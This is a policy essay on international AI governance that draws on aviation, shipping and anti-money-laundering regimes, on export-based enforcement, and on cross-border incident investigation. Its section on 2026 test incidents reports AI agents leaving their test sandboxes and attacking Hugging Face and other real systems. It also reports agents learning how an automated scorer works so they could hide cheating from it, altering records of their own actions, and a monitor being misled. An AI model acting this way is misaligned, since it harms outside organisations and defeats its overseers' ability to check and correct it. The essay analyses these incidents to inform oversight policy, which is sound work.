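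The European Commission's *EU Air Safety List* credits the list with prompting countries to improve their oversight before they are banned. This is plausible, but the Commission is judging its own policy. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 under ICAO, despite a huge increase in passengers. That comparison starts 55 years before ICAO's audit data begin, so it can't separate the effect of audits from that of other changes.

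A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that international treaties had mostly failed to achieve their intended effects. Agreements enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This supports using market access to enforce an AI baseline, though trade agreements may also do better because governments choose to enforce the ones they already want.

### Who judges the powerful

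Such systems are often criticised for letting powerful states judge others while avoiding judgment themselves. ICAO audits the United States too, but few countries have a market large enough for American airlines to fear losing it. After the 737 MAX crashes, which exposed serious failures at the FAA, other authorities grounded the aircraft but did not treat the United States as failing to meet safety standards or stop its airlines from adding routes.

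A downgraded country can retaliate. After the FAA downgraded India's rating in 2014, India imposed extra checks on American-registered aircraft, according to NBAA (2015), an association of business aircraft operators. The FAA restored the rating in April 2015. India had also worked on its deficiencies, so it is hard to tell how much the retaliation contributed.

The imbalance would be worse for AI, because the United States has many of the leading developers and would probably also have the most say over chip exports. If it rated other countries' AI regulators without accepting an outside rating of its own regulators, those countries could reasonably see the baseline as protection for American companies. They would have less reason to think so if independent auditors asked every member the same questions and published the results.

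### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulatory systems, instead of individual companies or models. Its auditors would check whether a state had adopted the minimum rules and could enforce them. The state's own regulator would license large training runs, the companies running them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could lose its licence for renting computing power to an unlicensed developer.

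Leaving oversight of companies to their national regulators helps protect the companies' secrets, but the international body would still need some technical knowledge to set good standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that states might have to brief a few trusted staff, or recommend a standard without revealing the discovery behind it.

To enforce the standards, members would ban imports of goods if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified state, and they would refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to such states. A shared export policy would prevent a buyer refused by one member from going to another.

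To be certified, a state would have to adopt these trade restrictions in its own law, which is the proposal's cleverest feature. Governments usually hope that others will punish a violator. Here, each government would lose its own certificate if it kept trading with the violator, so governments could avoid punishing it only by acting together. But the arrangement could collapse if one or two of the largest markets left, since the remaining members would have to choose between trading with those markets and keeping their certificates.

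Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests that a few major players could start the organisation and use their trade policies to attract others.

### Shipping and money laundering

Besides ICAO, the proposal draws on the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body.

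| | Aviation | Shipping | Money laundering | Proposed AI regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses states | ICAO, the FAA and the EU | IMO | FATF | International AI Organization |
| Who applies the pressure | Aviation authorities | Port authorities | Governments and banks | Customs and export authorities |
| What a failing state risks | New routes or all access | Delays, detention or refusal in port | Slower and costlier banking | AI sales and chip supplies |
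| What others can inspect | Aircraft, crew and papers | Ship, crew and papers | Customer and payment records | The finished model, but usually not its training |

Countries can check foreign ships more thoroughly than they could check foreign AI models. Owners can register a ship in a country with which they have almost no connection, so the country responsible for its safety may regulate it poorly. But port inspectors can board the ship and detain it if they find a problem. Ships from well-run states can also face extra inspections after visiting a port that does not comply, which gives their owners a reason to avoid it. An importing state could similarly test a foreign AI model, but the tests would reveal little about whether the developer had secured the model or contained it during training.

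FATF assesses whether a state has the right laws, and uses 11 intended outcomes to assess whether they work. An AI organisation should also assess both, because a government can copy another country's AI law in a week but take years to hire people who understand frontier models. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so it is hard to tell whether better compliance has reduced crime. An AI organisation that counted laws and procedures could have similar difficulty telling whether they had made AI development safer.

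Much of the exclusion that countries on FATF's lists face comes from banks, which must examine risky customers more closely and often decide that the business isn't worth the trouble. Cloud companies could play a similar role in AI. They already know who rents large numbers of chips, and a member state could require them to refuse customers from uncertified jurisdictions.

### How much market access has to be at stake

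In the worked game, exclusion deters a developer with a cautious rival only if the expected loss exceeds the extra 6 it would gain by rushing. A developer that rushes earns 56 in total. If all of that comes from sales and members always detect violations, exclusion works once members buy more than 11% of what it sells, because 11% of 56 is just over 6.

The required share rises quickly if detection is unreliable or if part of the gain, such as military advantage or faster AI research, does not come from sales.

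| Part of the gain that comes from sales | Members' share of sales needed if they always detect a violation | Share needed if they detect one in four |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11% | 43% |
| Half | 21% | 86% |
| One-tenth | No share is enough | No share is enough |

These figures assume that the rival stays cautious and that members impose the ban. They also leave out chips, which can matter even to a developer with no foreign customers. The table still suggests that losing market access would deter a company selling office software much more than a government project meant to get ahead of an enemy.

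### A small state that hosts a developer

Exclusion would probably work best against a small state. Suppose a country of two million people attracts a frontier developer with cheap electricity and light regulation. The developer imports all of its chips and makes 95% of its sales abroad. If the members detected one violation in four, the threat of exclusion would deter the developer as long as they bought at least 43% of its output. The government would also have a strong reason to comply, because the developer might leave if the country lost its certificate.

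A developer might not easily avoid a ban by moving its headquarters to a certified state. If the ban were based on where a model was trained, it would still cover the company's existing model after the move. The company would have to train a new model under the new state's rules or persuade the members to accept a thorough retrospective review.

Competence is a harder problem, because a country this small might have only a handful of people who could assess a frontier model, and the developer might try to hire them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the International AI Organization could monitor companies for states that wanted this, with each state keeping the power to punish them. ICAO's experience suggests outside help is useful. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped with training there, and Thailand also relied on foreign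 advice. But a developer that was the country's largest taxpayer could still persuade the government not to act on a bad report.

### A major power outside the regime

Russia is aviation's clearest example of a large country that others have excluded. In April 2022, Travel Tomorrow reported, the EU banned 21 Russian airlines because Russia had let airlines fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. The ban added little pressure on Russia, since the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft over the invasion of Ukraine. Russian airlines kept flying at home and to countries that still admitted them, and more than four years later they were still on the EU's list of banned airlines.

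FATF has also been cautious with Russia, suspending its membership in February 2023 but not blacklisting it at that time. An organisation whose members depend on a powerful state for trade may hesitate to give that state the lowest rating, whatever the auditors find.

An AI regime without China would be in a similar position. China has a large home market, and its government may value AI for reasons that have little to do with exports. Exclusion would still reduce Chinese companies' foreign sales and perhaps the money they could invest. But it would encourage China to replace foreign chips and build a separate market with its partners, which would make later threats of exclusion less effective.

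If the United States stayed outside, members would have an even harder choice. They would have to cut their own companies off from leading American models and accept lower productivity, or ignore the regime's main rule. Their threat to exclude American models would be credible only if they had good models of their own.

Chip controls can hurt even a country with a large home market, because building an advanced chip industry takes many years. But they give the country little incentive to join if joining wouldn't get it chips. The United States was already restricting chip sales to China when Trager and colleagues published their proposal in 2023. They expected certification to be necessary but not sufficient for access to chips. China would have little reason to open its regulatory system to auditors if the restrictions stayed in force. A credible offer would have to specify which chips a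 certified country could buy, and the United States might refuse to make one for military reasons.

An embargo also lets a state keep using the chips it already has. Suppose an excluded state can manage a training run of 10^25 FLOP and can buy no more chips. If the compute needed for a certain dangerous ability starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier illustration, the state could train a model with that ability in the third year. The embargo would keep the state behind the frontier, which would reduce competition for the lead, but the state could still develop older dangerous abilities.

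### Open weights

Open-weight models are the hardest case for an import ban. A developer in an uncertified state can put a model online, and someone in a member state can download it without a contract, a payment or a customs declaration, then run it on computers already in that state.

A ban could still discourage ordinary businesses from using the model. Members could forbid cloud companies to host it and other firms to sell products that contain it. Banks, hospitals and large software companies would mostly obey because they have a lot to lose. The ban would hurt a publisher that makes money from hosting or support, but would do little to deter one that wants prestige, has a state subsidy or believes that models should be free. It would not stop criminals from using the model.

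It would also be hard to find the model inside a longer supply chain. Suppose a carmaker has 200 suppliers and each has a 99% chance of correctly declaring which AI models it used. The chance that all 200 declarations are correct is 13% (0.99^200). A supplier might not know that a contractor had used a banned model to write some of its code. Trager and colleagues compare the problem with certified wood, which looks the same as any other wood and needs records at every stage. They note that digital assets can be marked, but acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

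It would be more practical to start with AI services and products that contain a model, and to leave out goods that were only designed with AI's help. This would exempt the carmaker's contractor but still cover the company selling access to the model. The state where the developer works would have to provide the main protection against a dangerous open model, before the model is published. If that state is outside the regime, chip controls are the remaining way to limit what it can train, but they don't affect weights that are already public.

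### Trade-law objections

A state whose AI products were banned could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions are probably compatible with trade law, although they note that how far the existing agreements apply to AI is debatable. The agreements allow measures that protect life and health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. They also let a state take action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

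Whether a trade measure passes the WTO's necessity test depends on how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe would easily count as important, but a ban on every model from an uncertified state would be harder to defend if members could test each model instead. Members could reply that testing a finished model doesn't show whether it was secure during training, or whether the developer used a more dangerous version internally. That reply is reasonable for a frontier model but weak for a small translation program, so a ban limited to frontier models would be easier to defend.

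A ban on goods made with the help of uncertified AI would be harder to defend under WTO rules. A chair designed by a banned model is no more dangerous than any other chair, so the members would be objecting only to how it was designed. Trager and colleagues say that the exceptions can "arguably" cover production methods. Basing the ban on an international standard would help, because WTO rules favour such standards over national ones. It would help less if only a few allies had written the standard, with no say for the excluded state.

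A government could just as easily use the security exception to protect its own AI companies from foreign competition, so relying on it may not avoid these arguments. A WTO case might not settle the matter either, because the organisation's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, after which a losing state could stall a ruling by appealing.

Members could make the ban fairer by letting a careful developer in an uncertified state apply for an exemption if it accepts inspection by a member's regulator. The EU has done this in aviation, allowing TAAG Angola Airlines to fly to Lisbon from 2009 while keeping other Angolan airlines out. But a developer with an exemption would have less reason to press its government for better regulation, and a state with only one frontier developer might then never seek certification.

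## Reporting and investigating incidents across borders

ICAO's audits find weaknesses that someone has already thought to check for. Investigators discover many of the others by studying accidents and near misses, and states have already agreed who investigates a crash, who else may take part and when reports are due. AI has no such international rules. A few governments require developers to report incidents, but when models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, the American reporting laws arguably did not apply.

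### How states investigate a crash

Under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, a state must open an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has an accident on its territory involving death, serious injury or a serious technical defect. Annex 13 to the Convention specifies which other states may participate and what rights they have, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The main participating states are those of registry, operator, design and manufacture. They can send accredited representatives with advisers, and the state where the accident happened can delegate all or part of the investigation to another state, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

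If a German airline's Boeing ran off the runway at Tokyo, Japan would lead the investigation. Germany would take part as the state of registry and of the operator, and the United States as the state of design and manufacture. Boeing's engineers could come as advisers to the American representative, so Japan would get help from people who know the aircraft without putting them in charge. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) supports more than 200 foreign investigations in this way, according to an NTSB budget request.

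The investigating state must send the other states involved a preliminary report with the basic facts within 30 days, though it need not publish that report. It must publish a final report as soon as possible, normally within 12 months. If it misses that date, it must issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident. It must also protect the evidence and assign the investigation to a body independent of the aviation authority, as IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) sets out. Independence matters because the authority may have approved a faulty design or failed to inspect an airline. In the United States, the NTSB investigates and makes recommendations, but the FAA decides whether to turn them into rules.

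Annex 13 makes prevention the only aim of an investigation. *Introduction to Accident Investigation* quotes the annex's statement that it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Pilots and engineers are more likely to admit a mistake if the investigator isn't also building a case against them. Courts and regulators can still punish people, but only in separate proceedings. American law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

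### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a programme for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It removes identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, although accidents and crimes don't qualify. ASRS now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has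 received more than two million since it began. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is, but the reports can reveal problems that nobody was looking for.

A government AI safety institute without enforcement powers could do the same job for AI. Engineers might report that a monitor missed a model's bad behaviour, or that a test environment unexpectedly had internet access. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same type of airliner, whereas anyone in the AI industry could probably guess which of five laboratories a detailed report came from.

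### Ukraine International flight 752

Annex 13 works badly when the state leading the investigation caused the crash. On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied this for three days, but it was still entitled to lead the investigation because the crash happened on its territory. Its investigators belonged to the civil aviation authority and had little power over the armed forces.

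Workers cleared the crash site with bulldozers within days. Iran kept the flight recorders until July, when French specialists read them in Paris. In its final report, in March 2021, Iran blamed an error by the operator of a missile unit. Ukraine and Canada rejected the report, partly because it did not properly explain why Iran had left its airspace open to airliners during a military alert. Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, but Annex 13 gives only limited rights to a state whose only connection with a crash is that its citizens died in it. Canada carried out its own forensic review, and in 2023 it joined Ukraine, Sweden and the United Kingdom in taking Iran to the International Court of Justice.

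An AI treaty would risk the same problem if it always put the developer's home state in charge of investigations, or if it put the victims' state in charge but left all the evidence with the developer.

### What AI developers have to report

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Applies to companies that signed it |
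| California's SB 53 | 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's framework | 15 days | Proposal |

The EU's shortest deadline, two days, applies when a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The EU code also requires the most follow-up. Developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

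New York's 72-hour reporting limit was among the most contentious points in negotiations over its law, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. But the reports can be very short. The state's form will ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. This information is enough to alert an official, but it would not help another developer avoid the same failure.

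In the European Commission's view, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. This resembles aviation's approach, except that the Commission both receives the reports and enforces the AI Act. Developers may therefore be as wary of reporting to it as pilots were of reporting to the FAA in 1975.

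### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agents (running copies of the models) were supposed to stay inside a closed environment. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and some 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible only on 20 July, and announced this on 21 July.

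OpenAI investigated itself with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May.

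Their report corrected early accounts that the agents were stealing the answers to a test. The agents could already produce the answers and were mainly looking for details of how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. They had also altered records of their own actions.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and it entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

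In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its search had missed. In July it had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, but Anthropic (2026) later concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and it called their behaviour misaligned. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR, which gives it some of the access an accident investigator would have.

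Other cases crossed borders. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

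### Why the reporting laws did not clearly apply

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. METR and Redwood published their findings about the altered records 16 days after the hearing.

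A developer may therefore have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it knows whether the law requires a report. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, since reports are supposed to produce that information. Annex 13 mostly avoids the problem because it defines an accident by its visible results, such as a death or serious damage to the aircraft.

Anthropic's framework improves on the state definition by counting the theft of a model's weights even if nobody gets hurt. But Anthropic's own four cases would probably not qualify either, since they involved no stolen weights or injuries and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, has a similar gap. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example when they introduced it, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting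 duty excludes events during structured testing. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Another weakness is that the deadlines usually start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time. New York's 72 hours would have begun a week after the attack on Hugging Face peaked, and about seven months after Anthropic's January case. Regulators could offset this weakness by requiring a minimum standard of monitoring and treating late discovery as a violation in itself.

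### What an Annex 13 procedure would have required

Both OpenAI and Hugging Face are based in the United States, so an American investigator would have led that case.

| Step | Under a rule like Annex 13 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the investigator | A government body independent of the company and its regulator | OpenAI, with outsiders it had invited |
| Securing the evidence | The investigator takes control of the logs | OpenAI kept them and supplied a selection |
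| Setting the scope | The investigator follows the evidence back to May or earlier | The outside review concentrated on one week |
| First account | Basic facts within 30 days | OpenAI's statement on 21 July |
| Final report | Within 12 months, after the parties comment | Reports by OpenAI and the outside researchers on 26 August |
| Recommendations | Addressed to anyone who could prevent a repeat, with a duty to reply | OpenAI decided what to change |

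OpenAI was much faster than Annex 13 would have required, but no investigator could insist on seeing something OpenAI would have preferred to withhold. The researchers said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. There is therefore no sign that OpenAI abused its position, but the next developer may be less cooperative.

Australia would have led the investigation in the Medicare case. The United States would have taken part as the state of both the designer and the operator, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. Australian investigators would still have needed American help to obtain the logs, because their legal powers stop at the border. An AI treaty would have to oblige the developer's state to preserve and hand over such evidence. In the British case, the institute that reported the incident had also run the test, so by Annex 13's logic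 somebody else should investigate.

The United States would also need an agency with investigators to send. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create one modelled on the NTSB, with power to compel documents and testimony. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. Their proposed agency would open an investigation only when clear triggers were met, and the law would protect some confidential information.

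### Logs, boundaries and secrets

Air crash investigators have wreckage and a flight recorder that the crew cannot rewrite. After an AI incident, investigators may have only logs, which the developer can delete and which OpenAI's agents managed to alter. Developers would therefore need to store a copy of the logs where their models cannot reach it, and keep it much longer than an airliner's recorder keeps its data. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would probably never have found the January case.

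The volume of evidence is also a problem. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. No human team could read that many. However, Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Investigators who rely on AI to read evidence would need to test their tools against cases like this.

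It is often unclear where an incident begins and ends. The Hugging Face attack could be dated from May, when the agents' unauthorised activity began, or from 8 July. Anthropic counted four attacks on the same organisation as one incident. Another of its cases affected 15 outside computer systems, and if these had been in 15 countries, each country could have claimed to be the state of occurrence. When an aviation accident happens over international waters, the state of registry takes responsibility, according to AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator. The nearest equivalent for AI is the developer's home state, which may want to protect the company. States could agree that the home state would lead an investigation only if no affected state wanted to, or that a neutral state would lead when the countries involved distrust each other.

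Trade secrets are easier to handle. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and Anthropic proposes the same for federal reports. Aircraft manufacturers also share confidential designs with investigators. But Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws limit sharing even between governments, which could leave an important warning with an agency that has no power to act on it. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements.

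The bigger difficulty is that, while a crash report helps readers prevent the next crash, a detailed AI incident report might also show attackers how to break into a company that has not yet fixed its systems. Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others to protect the affected organisations. Investigators could warn vulnerable companies privately and publish the details once those companies had repaired the flaw. This would be much harder between rival states, because each would worry that the other might exploit the flaw before it was repaired.

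### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China took a first step in September 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the channel alongside a wider dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government refers to "AI incidents". Both terms mean the same technology, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

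The main purpose of a cross-border alert system is to prevent misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Beijing could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a prompt warning might stop it from retaliating. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that the two countries need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, and do not have to trust each other first.

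In mid-November the most important details were still missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

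Earlier direct lines between the United States and China have a poor record. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the question is whether the governments will use the new channel effectively, and that the channel leaves out the private sector.

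Because the channel doesn't include companies, it could be useless when it matters most. A government can't warn about an incident it doesn't know about, and in July OpenAI took a week after the attack peaked to identify its own agents. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing might have called Washington before anyone there had heard of the problem, and a denial made in good faith would have been false. The channel would therefore need to carry questions as well as warnings. A government that received a question could require its developers to search their logs within, say, 48 hours, and then tell the other government only whether they had found a match.

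## Why rival states resist common rules and what aviation's history shows

The United States and China have agreed only to warn each other through the incident channel. A safety baseline would go much further by requiring each government to restrain its own developers and let its rival check that it had done so. Governments have at least six reasons to refuse, only some of which aviation's founders faced.

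### Six obstacles

Each government fears that the other will cheat. Wagman points out that the United States could lose its lead if American laboratories slowed down while China's kept going, and Beijing has the same worry about American laboratories. One-sided restraint might not make the restrained country safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that would help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction if its developer failed to secure it. A careful country would slow its own development and could still suffer the attack. Detection and penalties can deter cheating, and states could also treat a refusal to cooperate with checks as a violation in itself, as in nuclear inspections. Wagman also proposes that both sides agree in advance to pause when certain warning signs appear, such as a rapid rise in the share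 of AI research that AI does by itself. Each side would still need a way to detect those signs in the other's laboratories.

Checking compliance requires access to models and data centres, which governments don't want to give. An inspector who copied a model's weights could take the result of billions of dollars of work, and a data centre may also run intelligence programs. Inspectors could avoid much of this risk by counting chips and measuring electricity without ever seeing a model, though they would learn less about what the chips were doing.

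A lead in AI also has military value. Excluding military systems from the baseline only partly solves this problem, because a commercial model that finds software flaws for a bank can find them for an army too. A stronger argument for common rules is that a lead doesn't protect a country from its own accidents, and a model that escaped control might harm its own government first. Baker and colleagues note that shared dangers have pushed rivals to cooperate before, as happened with the United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But this argument will only persuade governments that believe the danger is real.

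The leading country may resist common rules because it thinks it could build the decisive system first and write the rules afterwards. In 2025 Baker and colleagues saw lawmakers in both the United States and China backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. However, the leader may never be in a better position to bargain. A handful of companies make nearly all the parts of advanced AI chips, which makes the chips relatively easy to track. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this will not be true for much longer. If the United States waited until China could make plenty of advanced chips at home, it would have less to offer China and would find China's chips harder to count.

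The country that is behind in AI suspects that safety standards are a trade weapon. A test that only American evaluators could run would favour American companies even if nobody intended it to. Published criteria, deadlines and written reasons for every refusal would help ease that suspicion, and so would letting that country's own experts repeat the test.

Finally, the two governments mean different things by "safe". China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", which no American government would accept in a treaty. Wagman would leave out censorship, privacy and surveillance and agree only on catastrophes, such as losing control of models that can copy themselves or evade oversight. That probably settles which dangers to cover, but not whether a given model poses them. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's safety institute as saying in 2024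 that tests could not yet certify a system as safe. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about the same model, and each government might accuse the other's evaluator of bad faith.

### What states agreed on in Chicago

Aviation had an easier start than AI. Everyone at the Chicago conference in November 1944 agreed that aircraft should not crash, and engineers already had 25 years of shared practice. ICAO traces that practice to 1919, when airlines from five European countries founded an association. In the 1930s, its members developed common standards on cockpits, fire prevention and ice. AI developers have only a few years of comparable experience testing for dangerous abilities.

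The delegates drafted technical annexes, and ICAO's Council adopted the first of them in final form in 1948. But the delegates failed to agree on who could fly where. The United States had far more transport aircraft than anyone else and wanted airlines to choose their own routes and how often to fly them. Britain, which had spent the war building fighters and bombers, wanted an international body to share out the traffic. Australia and New Zealand proposed that such a body should own the airlines on the main world routes. A side agreement that would have opened routes attracted few states, and the United States withdrew from it in 1946. That year Britain and the United States signed a deal in Bermuda on the routes between them, and many other pairs of states copied it.

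In 1944, states could agree on aviation safety and leave their commercial dispute for later because the two were fairly separate. Most of the early technical rules solved what economists call a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by doing the same thing and nobody gains by departing from it. For example, pilots on a collision course should both turn right, and a pilot who turned left would gain nothing. The same approach is harder to apply to AI because safety rules are part of the commercial dispute. If a rule delays a model for testing, a developer that breaks it while its rivals obey may get ahead.

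Some AI rules resemble the rules of the air. If every AI agent carried a label identifying its operator, a Chinese bank attacked by an agent could tell whether to call a company or a foreign government. Rival states would gain little by using their own formats, so they could probably agree on one quickly. But such rules would do little to reduce the pressure to cut safety work.

The timing also helped. As Microsoft notes, formal treaties were more likely to succeed at the end of the Second World War than they are now, when many overlapping organisations compete to make the rules.

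### How the Soviet Union and China joined

The Soviet Union accepted its invitation to the Chicago conference, then withdrew days before it opened, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland. It probably also wanted to keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace. It joined ICAO only in November 1970.

By then Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, was already flying to Western Europe, and in July 1968 it had started a service between Moscow and New York alongside Pan Am. The Soviet Union had obtained these routes through agreements with individual countries, without joining ICAO. But Aeroflot crews landing in London or New York had to follow local procedures, which were largely based on ICAO's standards. As a member, the Soviet Union could help write rules that its airline already had to follow abroad. Hijackings were also spreading, and no country could deal with them alone.

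China's entry depended more on diplomacy. The government that signed the Chicago Convention for China moved to Taiwan after losing the civil war in 1949. The United Nations gave China's seat to the People's Republic in October 1971, and ICAO's Council recognised the Beijing government the following month. Beijing accepted the convention in February 1974 and won a Council seat later that year. It had ordered ten Boeing 707s in 1972, and its airline opened routes to Tokyo and Paris in 1974. Like the Soviet Union, China joined at about the time it wanted to fly further abroad.

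ICAO membership didn't make either power transparent. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet Union secretly recovered the flight recorders and hid them, and Russia didn't give ICAO the tapes until 1993. Yet in May 1984 ICAO's members, including the Soviet Union, unanimously adopted an amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Rivals could agree on a narrow rule against a disaster they all wanted to avoid, even while one of them was hiding the evidence.

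Other countries could tolerate the Soviet Union staying out of the common aviation rules for 26 years because a badly regulated Soviet airliner mostly endangered Soviet passengers and gave its maker no advantage over Boeing. But if China or the United States stayed out of an AI baseline for even two years, its developers could take the lead.

### Whether AI offers a similar reason to join

An international airline needs foreign airports, so its government has to negotiate with other governments. Foreign markets matter much less to an AI developer with a large home market, and not at all to an army or a research laboratory that uses its own model.

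Chips may be the nearest equivalent to landing rights. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how a buyer uses exported chips, it might be able to replace bans on whole countries with narrower limits. China could then get more advanced chips for data centres that it opened to inspection, and the United States would learn something about how China used them. This offer will lose value as China's own chips improve. It is also harder to withdraw than landing rights, because chips keep working after delivery. Some designs would make a chip stop unless its owner regularly renewed a licence, but China would be very unlikely to accept such a control in American hands.

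A baseline could also give each government some confidence that its rival was restraining its AI development, but only if each could check the other's compliance. Aviation standards never needed to provide this assurance, and for AI it may be the strongest reason to join.

### The C919

The C919, a Chinese competitor to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 made by the state-owned company COMAC, shows what can happen when safety approval has a large commercial value. The aircraft first flew in May 2017, received its Chinese type certificate in September 2022 and carried its first paying passengers in May 2023 (于, 2026, *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*).

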